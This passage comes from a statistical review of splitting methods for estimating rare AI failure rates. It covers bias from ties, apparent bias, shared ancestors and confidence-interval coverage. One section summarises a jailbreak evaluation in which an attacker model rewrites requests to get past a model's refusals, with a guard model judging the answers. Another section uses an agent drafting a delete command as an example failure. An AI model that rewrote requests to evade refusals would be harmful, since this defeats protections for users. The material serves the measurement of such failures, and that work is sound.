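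The fit also treats the 512 rescaled numbers as independent. Wu and Hilton's QLD method relies on a similar assumption, and Parulekar and Liu acknowledge that their method makes the assumption explicit without removing it. Their program can also reach combinations of activations that no real text would produce.

On the Wu and Hilton benchmark, GA-AMLS gave fewer estimates of zero than the two importance samplers, which often found no inputs that produce the rarest tokens. It was also closer to the true probabilities on average than QLD, whose overestimates were largest for the rarest tokens. However, GA-AMLS's errors varied more from token to token than QLD's.

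Parulekar and Liu traced some of the worst underestimates, mostly on hexadecimal strings, to the tails of the fitted distribution. Repeating a run doesn't reveal this problem, because every repetition uses the same fit. Their diagnostics suggest that taking too few steps between levels was not the main cause. Parulekar and Liu recommend treating the estimates as diagnostic evidence and checking them on real inputs.

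### Learning the score from examples

In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) learn the progress score from labelled examples of failures and normal cases. A neural network turns each case into a list of numbers, and a "ruler" measures how close that list is to those of known failures, for example by its distance to the centre of the failures or its position along a chosen direction. The rest is ordinary subset simulation, in which each new level keeps roughly the highest-scoring tenth of the samples.

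Their first test used images of handwritten digits, and a failure was a random disturbance that changed the classifier's answer. They tried many rulers on 50 images, picked the five that best matched brute force, and tested those five on 100 other images. The reference failure rate for each image came from a million disturbed versions of it.

| Method | Average failure probability | Mean absolute error | False alarms (of 100 images) | Missed failures |
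|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 4.03 × 10⁻³ | – | – | – |
| SCARCE, five rulers | 4.02 to 4.03 × 10⁻³ | 1.1 to 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 20 to 37 | 0 to 2 |
| Traditional subset simulation | 9.64 × 10⁻³ | 5.7 × 10⁻³ | 70 | 0 |

Traditional subset simulation reported an average more than twice the true one, and reported failures on 70 images for which brute force found none. Wang and colleagues attribute both errors to an intermediate threshold that was too loose, which made the program count samples as failures too readily and stop too early. Stopping early inflates the estimate because each further level would have multiplied it by a number below one.

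The settings for the traditional method came from an earlier system that tests explanations of image classifiers. The result shows that a poor threshold can make an estimate very inaccurate, but not that subset simulation generally overestimates. SCARCE also had an advantage because its ruler was chosen for accuracy on the same kind of task.

Some of SCARCE's 20 to 37 false alarms could be real failures too rare to appear in a million reference samples. Such rarity cannot explain the traditional method's large overestimates, because a failure probability of several in a thousand would produce thousands of failures in the reference sample.

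### A stand-in for jailbreaks

Wang and colleagues studied jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to answer a request it should refuse. One model repeatedly rewrote requests to get past Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's refusals, and a third model, Llama-Guard, judged the answers. The ruler used Llama-Guard's internal activations.

Because they could not model the whole region of activations that corresponds to jailbreaks, they estimated the probability of a stand-in event, which is that the ruler's score exceeds a threshold. They then converted the result using labelled examples. Let T be a true jailbreak and A the stand-in event. The precision is the share of stand-in events that are jailbreaks, and the recall is the share of jailbreaks that are stand-in events. Both P(A) × precision and P(T) × recall equal the probability that A and T occur together, so

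P(T) = P(A) × precision / recall.

The best version set the threshold at the 75th percentile of the failures' scores, so only about a quarter of known jailbreaks exceed it, and the conversion has to account for the rest. If the stand-in event has a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵, a precision of 80% and a recall of 25%, the estimated failure probability is 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. If the recall is really 15% on the system of interest, that estimate is 40% too low, however accurately splitting measured the stand-in event.

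Wang and colleagues observed an error of this size. With a ruler based on the main direction of variation in the activations, their average error was 2.6%. When they applied the same ruler and conversion to jailbreaks from a different kind of attack, the error was about 42%. They reduced it to 2.9% by recalculating the precision and recall from labelled examples of the new attack. This requires examples of the failure, which a tester may not have if nobody has observed it yet.

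The 2.6% is also smaller than the uncertainty in the references, whose 95% intervals extend about 28% either way. The experiment also didn't measure a rare event directly. Jailbreaks succeeded in 5% to 25% of attacks, and Wang and colleagues multiplied this rate by an assumed share of users who are attackers. With one attacker per thousand users, the target rate is between 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. The rarity comes from the assumed share, so the test mostly measures whether the ruler separates jailbreaks from ordinary answers.

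### Runaway answers to random prompts

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only a model's answers, not its activations. The method converts 200 random numbers into a 40-token prompt, usually an unreadable mixture of characters, and then applies subset simulation to the numbers. The paper studies two types of failure. One is an answer of at least 20,000 tokens, with answer length as the progress score. The other is extreme repetition.

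In each of four settings, the average of five splitting runs fell within the 95% interval from naive Monte Carlo sampling. The paper claims accuracy only for the range of probabilities in these comparisons, so the estimates of about 2 to 3 × 10⁻⁴ for Claude Sonnet 4.6 are more uncertain if they fall below that range.

Their other results show that individual runs can be less accurate. Every answer of at least 32,768 tokens is also at least 20,000 tokens long, so the probability of reaching 32,768 can't be higher than that of reaching 20,000. For Qwen3-14B, however, the estimate rose from 3.9 × 10⁻³ at 20,000 tokens to 7.6 × 10⁻³ at 32,768. For a Nemotron model, it rose from 9.3 × 10⁻³ at 20,000 tokens to 1.5 × 10⁻² at 100,000. Unless the random conversion from numbers to prompts changed between runs, the two Qwen estimates must together be off by at least a factor of 1.9.

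Length is a questionable progress score for this failure. An ordinary answer of 700 tokens may be no closer to an endless loop than one of 300. Once an answer fails to stop, it tends to continue to whatever limit the tester sets, so few answers of intermediate length exist to guide the search. In one run on Qwen3-14B, the levels were 440, 645 and then 20,000 tokens.

Ties can also make the estimate too low. In another setting for Qwen3-14B, two successive levels both required 275 tokens, so every sample that passed the first also passed the second. The formula still multiplies the estimate by 0.1, which makes it a tenth of what it should be. Eshra and colleagues give no probability for that setting and acknowledge that their program doesn't correct for ties.

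### Choosing a progress score

Changing only the progress score had a large effect in every test that tried it. In the story test, it changed the variance by a factor of 12. In the jailbreak test, a distance-based score that had been among the best for digits gave an average error of 57%, compared with 2.6% for the score that worked best on the language model. GA-AMLS is the exception, because its score identifies the event exactly and its largest known errors come from the fitted distribution.

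A tester therefore needs a way to choose the score before knowing the failure rate. Wang and colleagues suggest comparing the distributions of a ruler's scores for normal cases and known failures, using a measure that penalises normal cases with failure-like scores. This measure ranked six families of rulers in nearly the same order as their actual errors, with a rank correlation of 0.83. For a single measure, a correlation that high would occur by chance about 3% of the time, but Wang and colleagues compared 14 measures and describe the evidence as preliminary.

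Liu and colleagues chose a score on one task and applied it to another, so their approach needs no examples of the new failure. Its gaps of 14% to 26% on harmful answers are a better guide to what a tester can expect than the gaps of 1% to 4% on the stories, but only for failures with probabilities of at least a few in a thousand.

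## Why can a splitting run be confident and wrong?

A poor progress score makes splitting estimates scatter more widely, but it does not necessarily bias them. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues, 2018) proves that adaptive splitting is unbiased for any progress score and any number of trajectories, provided the program meets certain conditions. But even a program that meets them can return an estimate that is far too low in nearly every run, and those low estimates can agree closely.

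### What the theorem requires

For levels fixed in advance, unbiasedness is an older result, which *Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021) credits to Amrein and Künsch. Adaptive levels are harder to analyse because the program chooses them from the same trajectories that it then counts. Earlier proofs assumed the ideal progress score, but Bréhier and colleagues drop that assumption. Their program starts with N complete trajectories, each with a weight of 1/N, and works in rounds:

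1. Find the highest score that each trajectory reaches, and set the level at the k-th lowest of these.
2. Discard every trajectory that never rises above the level. Because of ties, their number K can be larger than k.
3. Replace each discarded trajectory with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor. The copy follows its parent until the parent first exceeds the level, then continues with new random draws.
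4. Multiply the weight of the N current trajectories by (N − K)/N.
5. Stop when the level passes a preset maximum, and add up the weights of the trajectories that fail.

The proof works because no round changes the expected value of the final estimate. Copying doesn't change it because the weights shrink in proportion to the number of copies. Redrawing the end of a trajectory doesn't change it either, because the new ending has the same distribution as the parent's ending. The expected value is p at the start, so it is still p when the program stops.

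This argument needs four conditions:

- Each copy restores the complete state of its parent at the branch point and continues under the original system. For an agent, the state includes its files and anything else that affects what happens next.
- The program chooses each level, and decides whether to stop, using only what the trajectories did up to the current level. It must not look ahead to see which of them fail.
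- Each copy's weight is its parent's weight divided by the expected number of copies.
- The run ends after finitely many rounds. In addition, either the number of rounds has a fixed maximum or the weights of all trajectories, including discarded ones, always add up to exactly 1.

The estimate also has to include any discarded trajectories that failed. Programs usually delete discarded trajectories to save memory, which is safe only if every failing trajectory passes the highest level. This isn't true in the version of the ten-level walk with a hidden mistake, because nearly all runs with the mistake end at level 0. A program that counts failures only among the final survivors will average 2.86 × 10⁻⁶ however many times the tester repeats it, although the true value is 1.29 × 10⁻⁵.

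### Implementation choices that cause real bias

Ties are easy to mishandle. A copy ties with its parent if the parent peaked at the branch point and the copy never rises above it. Coarse scores, such as a judge's grades, produce many more ties. Bréhier and colleagues measured the effect of mishandling ties on a quantity that starts at 1 and drifts downwards with random noise, where reaching 1.9 before 0.1 counts as a failure. They used two noise levels, 100 trajectories per run and about six million runs.

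| Program | Average estimate, true value 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ | Average estimate, true value 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Discards exactly one trajectory per round, even in a tie | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹² |
| Same, but also branches copies from points exactly at the level | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.1 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The second program's estimate for the rarer event is 86 times too low. Bréhier and colleagues attribute the low estimates to extra rounds, each of which multiplies the estimate by a factor below 1.

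Mishandled ties can also make an estimate too high. On the ten-level walk, each trajectory's highest score is a whole number, so many trajectories tie. From most levels, about 750 of 1,000 get no further. A correct program discards all 750 at once and multiplies the weights by 0.25. A program that always discards exactly 250 takes three rounds to remove them and multiplies the weights by 0.75³, or 0.42. By the top of the walk it has used 27 rounds, and its estimate is about 4 × 10⁻⁴, which is about 150 times too high.

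Stopping rules can bias an estimate. Under the theorem, a program can stop early as long as it still adds up the weights of the trajectories that fail. Webb and colleagues' program reports zero below a chosen limit, which lowers the average by no more than that limit.

A run can also end because all the trajectories tie, which leaves no survivors to copy. Its estimate is then zero, and the tester has to include that zero in the average. In one of Bréhier and colleagues' experiments, 38% of the runs that used the best progress score returned zero. Leaving those runs out would have multiplied the average by 1.6.

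Dropping trajectories that fall far back saves computation, but some of them would have climbed again and ended in failure. Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues (1996), in *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation*, calculate the resulting bias for a queue that has to climb 20 levels. Dropping every trajectory that falls 5 levels below its starting level makes the estimate 19% too low on average, while waiting until it has fallen 10 levels reduces the bias to 0.4%. A tester who ends an agent's run as soon as the agent seems to be back on track introduces the same kind of bias.

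The theorem also assumes that each copy's new ending comes from the right distribution. This is automatic when the original system continues from the branch point, but not when the program copies complete inputs and changes them through a Markov chain of small random steps. For this second version, Cérou and Guyader prove that the estimate converges to p as the number of samples grows and that its error approaches a normal distribution. Neither result shows that the estimate is unbiased with, say, 1,000 samples.

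If the chain takes too few steps, the copies stay close to their parents and the estimate can be biased, as Webb and colleagues found for image classifiers. One check is to double the number of steps and see whether the average estimate changes. This check can't detect bias that arises because part of the failure region lies across a gap the chain never crosses, since the average then stays the same.

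### A correct program on the walk with a shortcut

Even without any of these faults, splitting can give a misleading result. On the ten-level walk with the first-step shortcut, where the true failure probability is 1.29 × 10⁻⁵, about 99 in 100 runs with 1,000 starting trajectories miss the shortcut. They return about 2.9 × 10⁻⁶, with a standard error of 17%. In the remaining run, one trajectory takes the shortcut. It starts with a weight of 1/1,000, so the run returns roughly 10⁻³. The average is

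0.99 × 2.86 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.28 × 10⁻⁵,

which matches the true value apart from rounding. The estimator is unbiased, but 99% of its estimates are about 4.5 times too low and the rest are nearly 80 times too high.

A careful tester might repeat the run 20 times. There is about an 82% chance that none of these runs includes the shortcut. The average is then close to 2.9 millionths, with a textbook 95% interval from about 2.6 to 3.1 millionths, but the true value is 12.9 millionths. If one run includes the shortcut, the average jumps to about 53 millionths, about four times the true value, and the interval becomes so wide that it includes zero. Only about 18% of such studies have an interval that contains the true value.

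A 95% chance of seeing the shortcut at least once requires about 300 runs, or 300,000 starting trajectories. Naive Monte Carlo needs the same number of trajectories, because the shortcut occurs before splitting has copied anything. Starting one run with 20,000 trajectories instead of 20 runs with 1,000 each doesn't change the chance of missing it. A better progress score doesn't help either, since all trajectories look the same before the first step.

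Splitting therefore provides no more information about one-step failures than its starting trajectories do. If none of 20,000 starting trajectories contains such a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ on its probability, about 50 times the estimate the tester would report.

### Apparent bias

Researchers call this pattern apparent bias. The estimator is unbiased, but it looks biased because the study is too small to include the rare runs with very high estimates.

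Bréhier and colleagues studied this problem with a particle that moves at random over a landscape with two deep valleys connected by two channels. The particle starts near the bottom of the first valley, and the rare event is reaching the bottom of the second before falling back. At the three temperatures they tested, the probability of this event ranged from about 2 × 10⁻⁹ down to 6 × 10⁻¹¹. They used 100 trajectories per run and compared three progress scores that a tester might reasonably choose: distance from the first valley, closeness to the second, and horizontal position.

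With up to six million runs per score, the confidence intervals for the three scores overlapped at all three temperatures, as the theorem predicts. They did not overlap when there were too few runs, and those results could have led someone to conclude that the program was biased. The rarer the event, the more runs it took for the intervals to overlap. At an even lower temperature, they still did not overlap after six million runs.

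The running averages also jumped whenever a single run returned an extremely high estimate. The table shows how much the average at the lowest of the three main temperatures depended on the 100 highest of six million estimates.

| Progress score | Average of all runs | Average without the highest 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the first valley | 6.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 5.6 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Closeness to the second valley | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
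| Horizontal position | 6.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |

When the score was closeness to the second valley, 100 runs contributed 90% of the average. After six million runs, that average was still about twice as high as the other two.

The two channels explain most of this. At this temperature, the upper channel carries about three quarters of the probability. When the score was the horizontal position, only about one run in 2,700 had all its successful trajectories in the upper channel. Those runs gave an average estimate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ for runs that used only the lower channel. A study with 1,000 runs would have roughly a 70% chance of including none of the high estimates. In that case, its average would be nearly four times too low. When the score was the distance from the first valley, about half of the successful runs used each channel, and the estimates varied much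 less.

Bréhier and colleagues then used a second landscape, with an adjustable shape, to check whether the problem came from the number of routes or the rarity of the event. With one route, four different scores gave similar scatter, even for very small probabilities. With two routes, the horizontal position gave much more scatter than the other three scores, which treat the two routes alike. The probability was about the same in both cases, so the difference came from the number of routes rather than the rarity.

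### The original queue example

Bréhier and colleagues trace the idea of apparent bias to *A large deviations perspective on the efficiency of multilevel splitting*, by Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues (1998). A companion paper by Glasserman's group, *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities*, tests splitting on a system with known probabilities. Jobs pass through two queues in turn, and the rare event is that the second queue reaches a target length before the whole system empties. The progress score is the length of the second queue.

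| Busier queue | Target length | True value | Estimate | Reported error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 20 | 1.27 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | ±2.4% |
| Second | 100 | 1.05 × 10⁻³⁰ | 9.73 × 10⁻³¹ | ±20% |
| First | 20 | 3.82 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.85 × 10⁻⁶ | ±3.9% |
| First | 60 | 3.47 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 9.61 × 10⁻¹⁹ | ±73% |
| First | 100 | 3.16 × 10⁻³⁰ | 7.85 × 10⁻³² | ±188% |

In the last row the estimate is 40 times too low, and even the top of the reported range is 14 times too low. When the first queue is busier and the second becomes very long, the most likely cause is that the first filled up and then drained into it. A trajectory on course for the rare event therefore has a long first queue when the second is halfway to its target. But most trajectories that reach the halfway level have a short first queue, and the program makes most of its copies from those.

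For a target length of 20, the same program with the same score gave an estimate within 1% of the true value, so a test on this easier version of the problem would have given the tester no warning.

The 1998 paper concludes that the levels must be consistent with the most likely path to the rare event, and that splitting often falls short of the best possible efficiency even then. Bréhier and colleagues give a related criterion for a good score, which is that the mix of routes among the trajectories that reach a level should not change much from one level to the next. A tester who can label the routes can check this within a single run, but the check can't reveal a route that no trajectory has taken.

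### Copies that share ancestors

Splitting usually ends with many failing trajectories, but they may descend from very few starting trajectories. In one run that Bréhier and colleagues show, all 20 final trajectories came from two ancestors. Trajectories from the same run also tend to take the same route. In the two-channel experiments, only 1% to 3% of successful runs ended with trajectories in both channels, so 100 trajectories from one run often provided evidence about only one channel.

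An evaluator can check a splitting run by recording each trajectory's starting ancestor, then counting the ancestors behind the final failures and calculating each one's share of the failing weight. If one or two ancestors contribute most of that weight, the estimate depends on a few early events, even if the run contains many failures.

This diagnostic is misleading on the walk with the shortcut. In a typical run that misses the shortcut, the final failures descend from roughly 50 starting trajectories, so the run looks reliable. In a run that includes the shortcut, a single ancestor contributes more than 99% of the failing weight. A tester who rejected runs with too few ancestors would therefore reject the runs that bring the average up to the true value.

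The rate of zero estimates can mislead in the same way. In the two-channel experiments, at the lowest of the three main temperatures, only 8% of runs that used horizontal position as the score gave an estimate of zero, compared with 38% of runs that used distance from the first valley. Distance was still a far better score, because its estimates didn't depend on a few extreme runs.

### Variances added level by level

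A common way to calculate a splitting run's standard error is to treat each level as a separate experiment and add up the relative variances:

relative variance ≈ Σ (1 − pᵢ) / (N pᵢ).

Here pᵢ is the share of trajectories that pass level i. The formula is correct if every trajectory at a given level has the same chance of passing the next one. This holds on the ten-level walk without the shortcut, because every trajectory enters a level in the same state, but it rarely holds for more complicated systems. Cérou and Guyader note that the simple variance argument applies to an idealised case where the program can estimate each level independently.

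Glasserman and colleagues calculated in 1996 what happens when the chance of passing the second level varies between trajectories that reach the first. In their two-level example, this adds approximately

(variance of the second-level chance) / (m × its mean squared)

to the relative variance, where m is the expected number of trajectories that reach the first level. Making more copies of each trajectory does not reduce this term.

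In the earlier database example, 20 runs entered the directory and 5% of their 1,000 copies drafted the delete command. Suppose that 5% is an average over two kinds of run. One in ten of the runs that enter the directory has misread its instructions and drafts the command half the time, and the others never draft it. For these two stages, the level-by-level formula gives a standard error of 26%, but the correct figure is 71%. There is also a 12% chance that none of the 20 runs has misread its instructions, which would make the estimate zero.

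A tester can detect this problem in a single run by comparing the pass rates of different parents' copies. Here, two parents would typically have about 25 of their 50 copies draft the command, and the other 18 would have none. The tester can also repeat the complete run several times and compare the scatter of the estimates with what the formula predicts.

Both diagnostics depend on the sample including the dangerous kind of trajectory. If only one in 10,000 of the runs that enter the directory had misread its instructions, a sample of 20 would almost never include one, and the parents' pass rates would look alike. When a run misses the shortcut on the walk, the formula gives a standard error of 17%. In 82% of studies with 20 runs, the estimates also scatter by about 17%, so the formula appears correct.

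### Skewed estimates

A splitting estimate is a product of many factors, so its distribution is skewed, with most estimates below the average and a few far above it. The skew remains even with the ideal progress score. Citing *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015), Bréhier and colleagues explain that if the program discards one trajectory at a time, the ratio of the estimate to p approximately follows a log-normal distribution with median e^(−σ²/2), where σ² = ln(1/p)/N.

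For p = 10⁻⁹, the formula gives the following values:

| Trajectories per run | Median estimate | Share of runs that are too low |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35p | 76% |
| 100 | 0.90p | 59% |
| 1,000 | 0.99p | 53% |

With an ideal score, running a thousand trajectories removes nearly all of the skew. The much stronger skew in the two-channel experiments therefore comes mainly from the choice of score and from runs that miss a channel.

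To check for skew, a tester can plot the running average and recalculate it without the highest few estimates. Sudden jumps, or a large drop when those estimates are removed, mean that the study needs more runs. However, neither sign can appear before the first very high estimate. On the walk with the shortcut, the running average stays near 2.9 millionths for an average of about 100 runs. If the shortcut first appears in run 100, the running average jumps to about 12.8 millionths. Discarding that run as an outlier would bring back the original error, and so would reporting the median, which stays near 2.9 millionths however many runs the tester makes.

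Bréhier and colleagues recommend repeating the estimate with different progress scores, numbers of trajectories and numbers of discards per round, and continuing until the confidence intervals overlap. All these versions have the same expected value, so a clear disagreement between them means that there are too few runs or that the program has a fault. This comparison exposed the problem in the two-channel experiments, but it would often miss it on the walk with the shortcut. With three scores and 20 runs for each, there is a 55% chance that none of the 60 runs includes the shortcut, in which case the three estimates would agree and all be 4.5 times too low.

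## How reliable are the confidence bounds?

A tester who bases an assurance claim on a splitting estimate needs a confidence interval with the stated coverage. The usual formula for this interval comes from an idealised form of adaptive splitting, in which the full distribution of the estimate is known.

### The interval in the idealised case

Suppose the program discards only the lowest-scoring of its N trajectories at each step and, instead of copying a survivor, draws a new trajectory from the distribution of all those that score higher. It stops when all N trajectories have failed. Each step multiplies the estimate by 1 − 1/N, so after M steps

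p̂ = (1 − 1/N)^M.

Walter (2014), in *Moving Particles*, derives the distribution of M by replacing each score with −ln of the probability of scoring higher. The new scores follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, and failure begins at ln(1/p). The lowest of N such scores lies 1/N above zero on average. Because the exponential distribution is memoryless, the next level after each replacement is again 1/N higher on average. M, the number of steps needed to reach ln(1/p), therefore follows a Poisson distribution with mean N ln(1/p).

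From this, the average of p̂ is exactly p, and its relative variance is p^(−1/N) − 1, which is close to ln(1/p)/N when N is large. The logarithm of p̂ is then roughly normal. This gives the 95% interval that Bachoc, Bachouch and Lenôtre (2014), in *Hastings-Metropolis algorithm on Markov chains for small-probability estimation*, use:

p̂ × exp(±1.96 √(ln(1/p̂)/N)).

For an estimate of 10⁻⁶ with N = 100, ln(1/p̂) is 13.8 and the square root of ln(1/p̂)/N is 0.37. The interval runs from 0.48 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.07 × 10⁻⁶, a factor of about 2.1 either way. The program needs fewer than 1,500 trajectories on average to produce this estimate, while naive Monte Carlo would need about seven million for the same relative error.

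M is a Poisson count, so the tester can also use an exact confidence interval for its mean instead of the normal approximation. If the program takes 1,382 steps, the 95% interval is about 1,310 to 1,457. Dividing these bounds by N and converting back gives 0.47 to 2.04 millionths for p.

The choice of formula matters when N is small. The table gives the coverage of two nominal 95% intervals at p = 10⁻⁶, calculated from the Poisson distribution. The plain interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and the log interval is the formula above.

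| N | Plain: coverage | Plain: upper end below p | Log: coverage | Log: upper end below p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 35% | 91% | 8.4% |
| 100 | 90% | 9.9% | 94.7% | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | 94.5% | 4.3% | 94.9% | 2.8% |

The interval's upper bound should fall below the true failure rate p in only 2.5% of runs. With the plain interval and N = 100, it falls below p in 10% of runs. Nearly all of the plain interval's misses are in this direction, which is dangerous because it understates the failure rate. With the exact Poisson interval, the upper bound falls below p in at most 2.5% of runs for any N.

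### Which assumptions an agent breaks

The idealised case in *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* assumes that the scores have a continuous distribution, so ties never occur, and that the program can draw a new trajectory from the exact distribution above any level.

An agent usually violates both assumptions, because coarse scores produce ties and copies share their parent's history. If the program instead changes complete inputs in small random steps, the idealised result holds in the limit of infinitely many steps. Walter used 20 steps per replacement in examples with normally distributed inputs, and found that the distribution of M stayed close to Poisson even for small N. Unlike text, those inputs can be changed gradually.

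Several central limit theorems relax these assumptions. They show that the estimate's error, multiplied by √N, approaches a normal distribution as N grows.

Bréhier, Goudenège and Tudela (2018), in *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting*, keep the idealised sampling but let the program discard any fixed number of trajectories per step. The limiting relative variance is still ln(1/p)/N. They also simulated the program at p = e⁻⁶ (about 0.0025), discarding ten trajectories per step, with a million runs at N = 100, 100,000 at N = 1,000 and 10,000 at N = 10,000. The histograms of the estimates looked more normal as N grew. At N = 10,000, they looked normal whether the program discarded 1, 10 or 100 trajectories per step. But the simulations drew every replacement from the exact distribution, so they tested only whether N was large enough. Bréhier,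 Goudenège and Tudela also note that nobody knows how fast the estimates become normal, and that the speed may depend on p.

For programs that move copies by random steps, Cérou and Guyader's theorem also shows that choosing the levels during the run is, in the limit, as precise as using fixed levels in the best positions.

The theorem closest to an agent's situation is in Cérou, Delyon and colleagues (2018), *On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*. Here each copy continues its parent's trajectory, as a copied agent would. The variance has an extra term, which depends on how much the chance of eventual failure differs between trajectories that have just reached the same level. Let c be the variance of that chance divided by its squared mean. Rearranging the formula shows that each stretch of the climb contributes 1 + 2c times its idealised share, so if c is the same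 at nearly all levels,

relative variance ≈ (1 + 2c) × ln(1/p)/N.

If the progress score is ideal, c is zero and the simple formula is right. Suppose instead that only some of the trajectories arriving at each level can still fail, all with the same chance. For p = 10⁻⁶ and N = 100, the interval then widens as follows:

| Share that can still fail | c | Variance compared with the idealised case | Interval factor either way |
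|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 1 | 2.1 |
| Half | 1 | 3 | 3.5 |
| One in ten | 9 | 19 | About 24 |

The idealised formula gives a factor of 2.1 in all three cases. The last row is only a rough guide, because N = 100 is too small for the normal approximation when the errors are that large.

Even this theorem does not cover agents, because it requires trajectories and scores that change continuously, and an agent's score can jump after a single command. It also requires every possible starting state to have at least some fixed positive chance of failure. Cérou and colleagues leave other kinds of process to future work.

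### Intervals from repeated runs and the bootstrap

The tester can avoid these formulas by doing several complete, independent splitting runs and calculating an interval from the spread of their estimates. The interval accounts for shared ancestors and an uneven chance of failure if there are enough runs for these effects to appear.

A 95% confidence interval based on only a few runs needs a larger multiplier than the usual 1.96. For five runs, the multiplier is 2.78, from Student's t distribution. With 1.96, a nominal 95% interval from five normally distributed estimates has only about 88% coverage. Liu and colleagues' tests on harmful answers and Eshra and colleagues' tests on runaway answers both used five runs per setting.

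The bootstrap draws from the observed runs with replacement, averages each new set, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of these averages. It doesn't assume the estimates are normal, but the range is too narrow for small samples. With five runs, its coverage is roughly 85% even when the estimates are normal. Its upper end can't exceed the highest observed estimate. The tester must resample complete runs, because resampling the final trajectories within one run would treat copies of the same ancestor as independent.

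The ten-level walk, with and without its first-step shortcut, shows how the three methods compare. Each run starts with 1,000 trajectories.

| Nominal 95% interval | Coverage without the shortcut | Coverage with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Level-by-level formula, one run | About 95% | Almost 0 |
| Student's t, 20 runs | About 95% | About 18% |
| Bootstrap, 20 runs | About 93% | About 18% |

The 18% are the studies in which at least one run includes the shortcut, so the bootstrap does no better than Student's t.

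Walter shows that, in the idealised case, K runs of N trajectories are equivalent to one run of KN trajectories, so the tester can add up the steps from all the runs and calculate a single estimate. For ten runs with p = 10⁻⁶ and N = 100, this estimate has about 6% less variance than the average of ten separate estimates.

Outside the idealised case, pooling the steps can introduce an error that more runs don't remove, because pooling amounts to taking the geometric mean of the estimates. On the walk with the shortcut, p is 1.29 × 10⁻⁵, but the geometric mean approaches about 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ as the number of runs grows, so the interval would shrink around the wrong value. The ordinary average approaches p, so it is the safer choice for testing an agent.

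### How to measure coverage

To measure coverage, a tester needs a task whose exact failure probability is known and has to repeat the whole study many times. Each repetition should include every step of a real study, such as choosing the levels, making the repeated runs and calculating the interval.

If the true coverage is C and the tester makes S studies, the standard error of the measured coverage is √(C(1−C)/S). At a coverage of 95%, reducing this error to one percentage point takes

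S = 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.01² = 475 studies.

Running 475 studies, each with 20 runs of 1,000 trajectories, takes 9.5 million starting trajectories. This is easy for the ten-level walk but requires far too much computation for most agents. Detecting coverage that is far too low takes fewer studies. If true coverage is 18%, a tester will almost certainly notice after 20 studies.

Three details affect the result:

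- The tester should count misses on each side separately. For a safety decision, the important figure is how often the upper end falls below p. Measuring a rate of 2.5% to within half a percentage point takes 975 studies.
- Studies that return an estimate of zero must count. The log interval is undefined for them, so they are misses unless the method supplies some other upper bound.
- A noisy reference can make a good interval look bad. Suppose the estimator has a standard error of 10% and the reference happens to be 28% off, a typical error for one based on 13 failures. A correct 95% interval would then contain the reference only about 20% of the time.

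### Published evidence on coverage

The published tests of splitting on language models compare its estimates with reference values, but none measures how often its confidence intervals contain the true value. Kim and colleagues did measure this coverage, but for a method that changes which maths problems it samples and, unlike splitting, doesn't copy trajectories.

Evidence from other fields is also limited. Bachoc and colleagues tested the log interval on a simplified model of neutrons passing through a shield, in which each neutron undergoes a series of random collisions. They made 100 independent estimates with N = 200 and compared them with the range predicted by the idealised theory. With 300 random steps per replacement, the estimates showed no visible bias. The design is sensible, but the failure probability was 0.13, which is not rare. With only 100 estimates, a measured coverage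 near 95% also has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the test could not reliably distinguish 95% coverage from 91%.

In the competition of model checkers, the importance sampler DFTRES produced intervals that missed an exact value. This shows that intervals can fail badly, but one interval per setting isn't enough to show how often they fail.

Wang and colleagues report six 95% intervals for SCARCE's estimates of jailbreaks from a new kind of attack, and all six contain the target. This is weak evidence that the intervals are reliable, because even six independent successes would be consistent with true coverage as low as 61%. The intervals also leave out uncertainty in the precision and recall used to convert estimates for the stand-in event into estimates for jailbreaks.

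The omission matters because the intervals use values recalculated for the new attack. If a tester scales the intervals down to match the estimates from the original values, four of the six exclude the target. Those four include both intervals from the largest runs, which used 200,000 samples per level. More sampling narrowed these intervals but did not correct the conversion.

### SCARCE's guarantee limits overestimates

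Wang and colleagues also prove a bound that does not depend on a normal approximation. At each level l, they divide the running estimate P̂ by the true probability P of reaching that level. The ratio starts at 1. If its expected value never increases from one level to the next, a result called Ville's inequality limits how high it can climb:

P(the ratio ever reaches 1/δ) ≤ δ.

With δ = 0.05, there is at most a 5% chance that the estimate is ever 20 or more times the true value. The guarantee is "anytime-valid", meaning it holds at every level, so the tester can look at the running estimate and stop whenever they like. But if they stop early, the estimate is of the probability of reaching the level where they stopped, not the probability of failure.

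Rearranging the inequality gives P > δ × P̂, which is a lower bound on the true probability. With an estimate of 10⁻⁵, we can say with 95% confidence that P is above 5 × 10⁻⁷, but P could still be 10⁻³ or higher. The paper's appendix describes the reported probability as "a statistically valid upper bound", but the theorem doesn't support that reading. An assurance claim needs a limit on how far the estimate can fall below the true probability.

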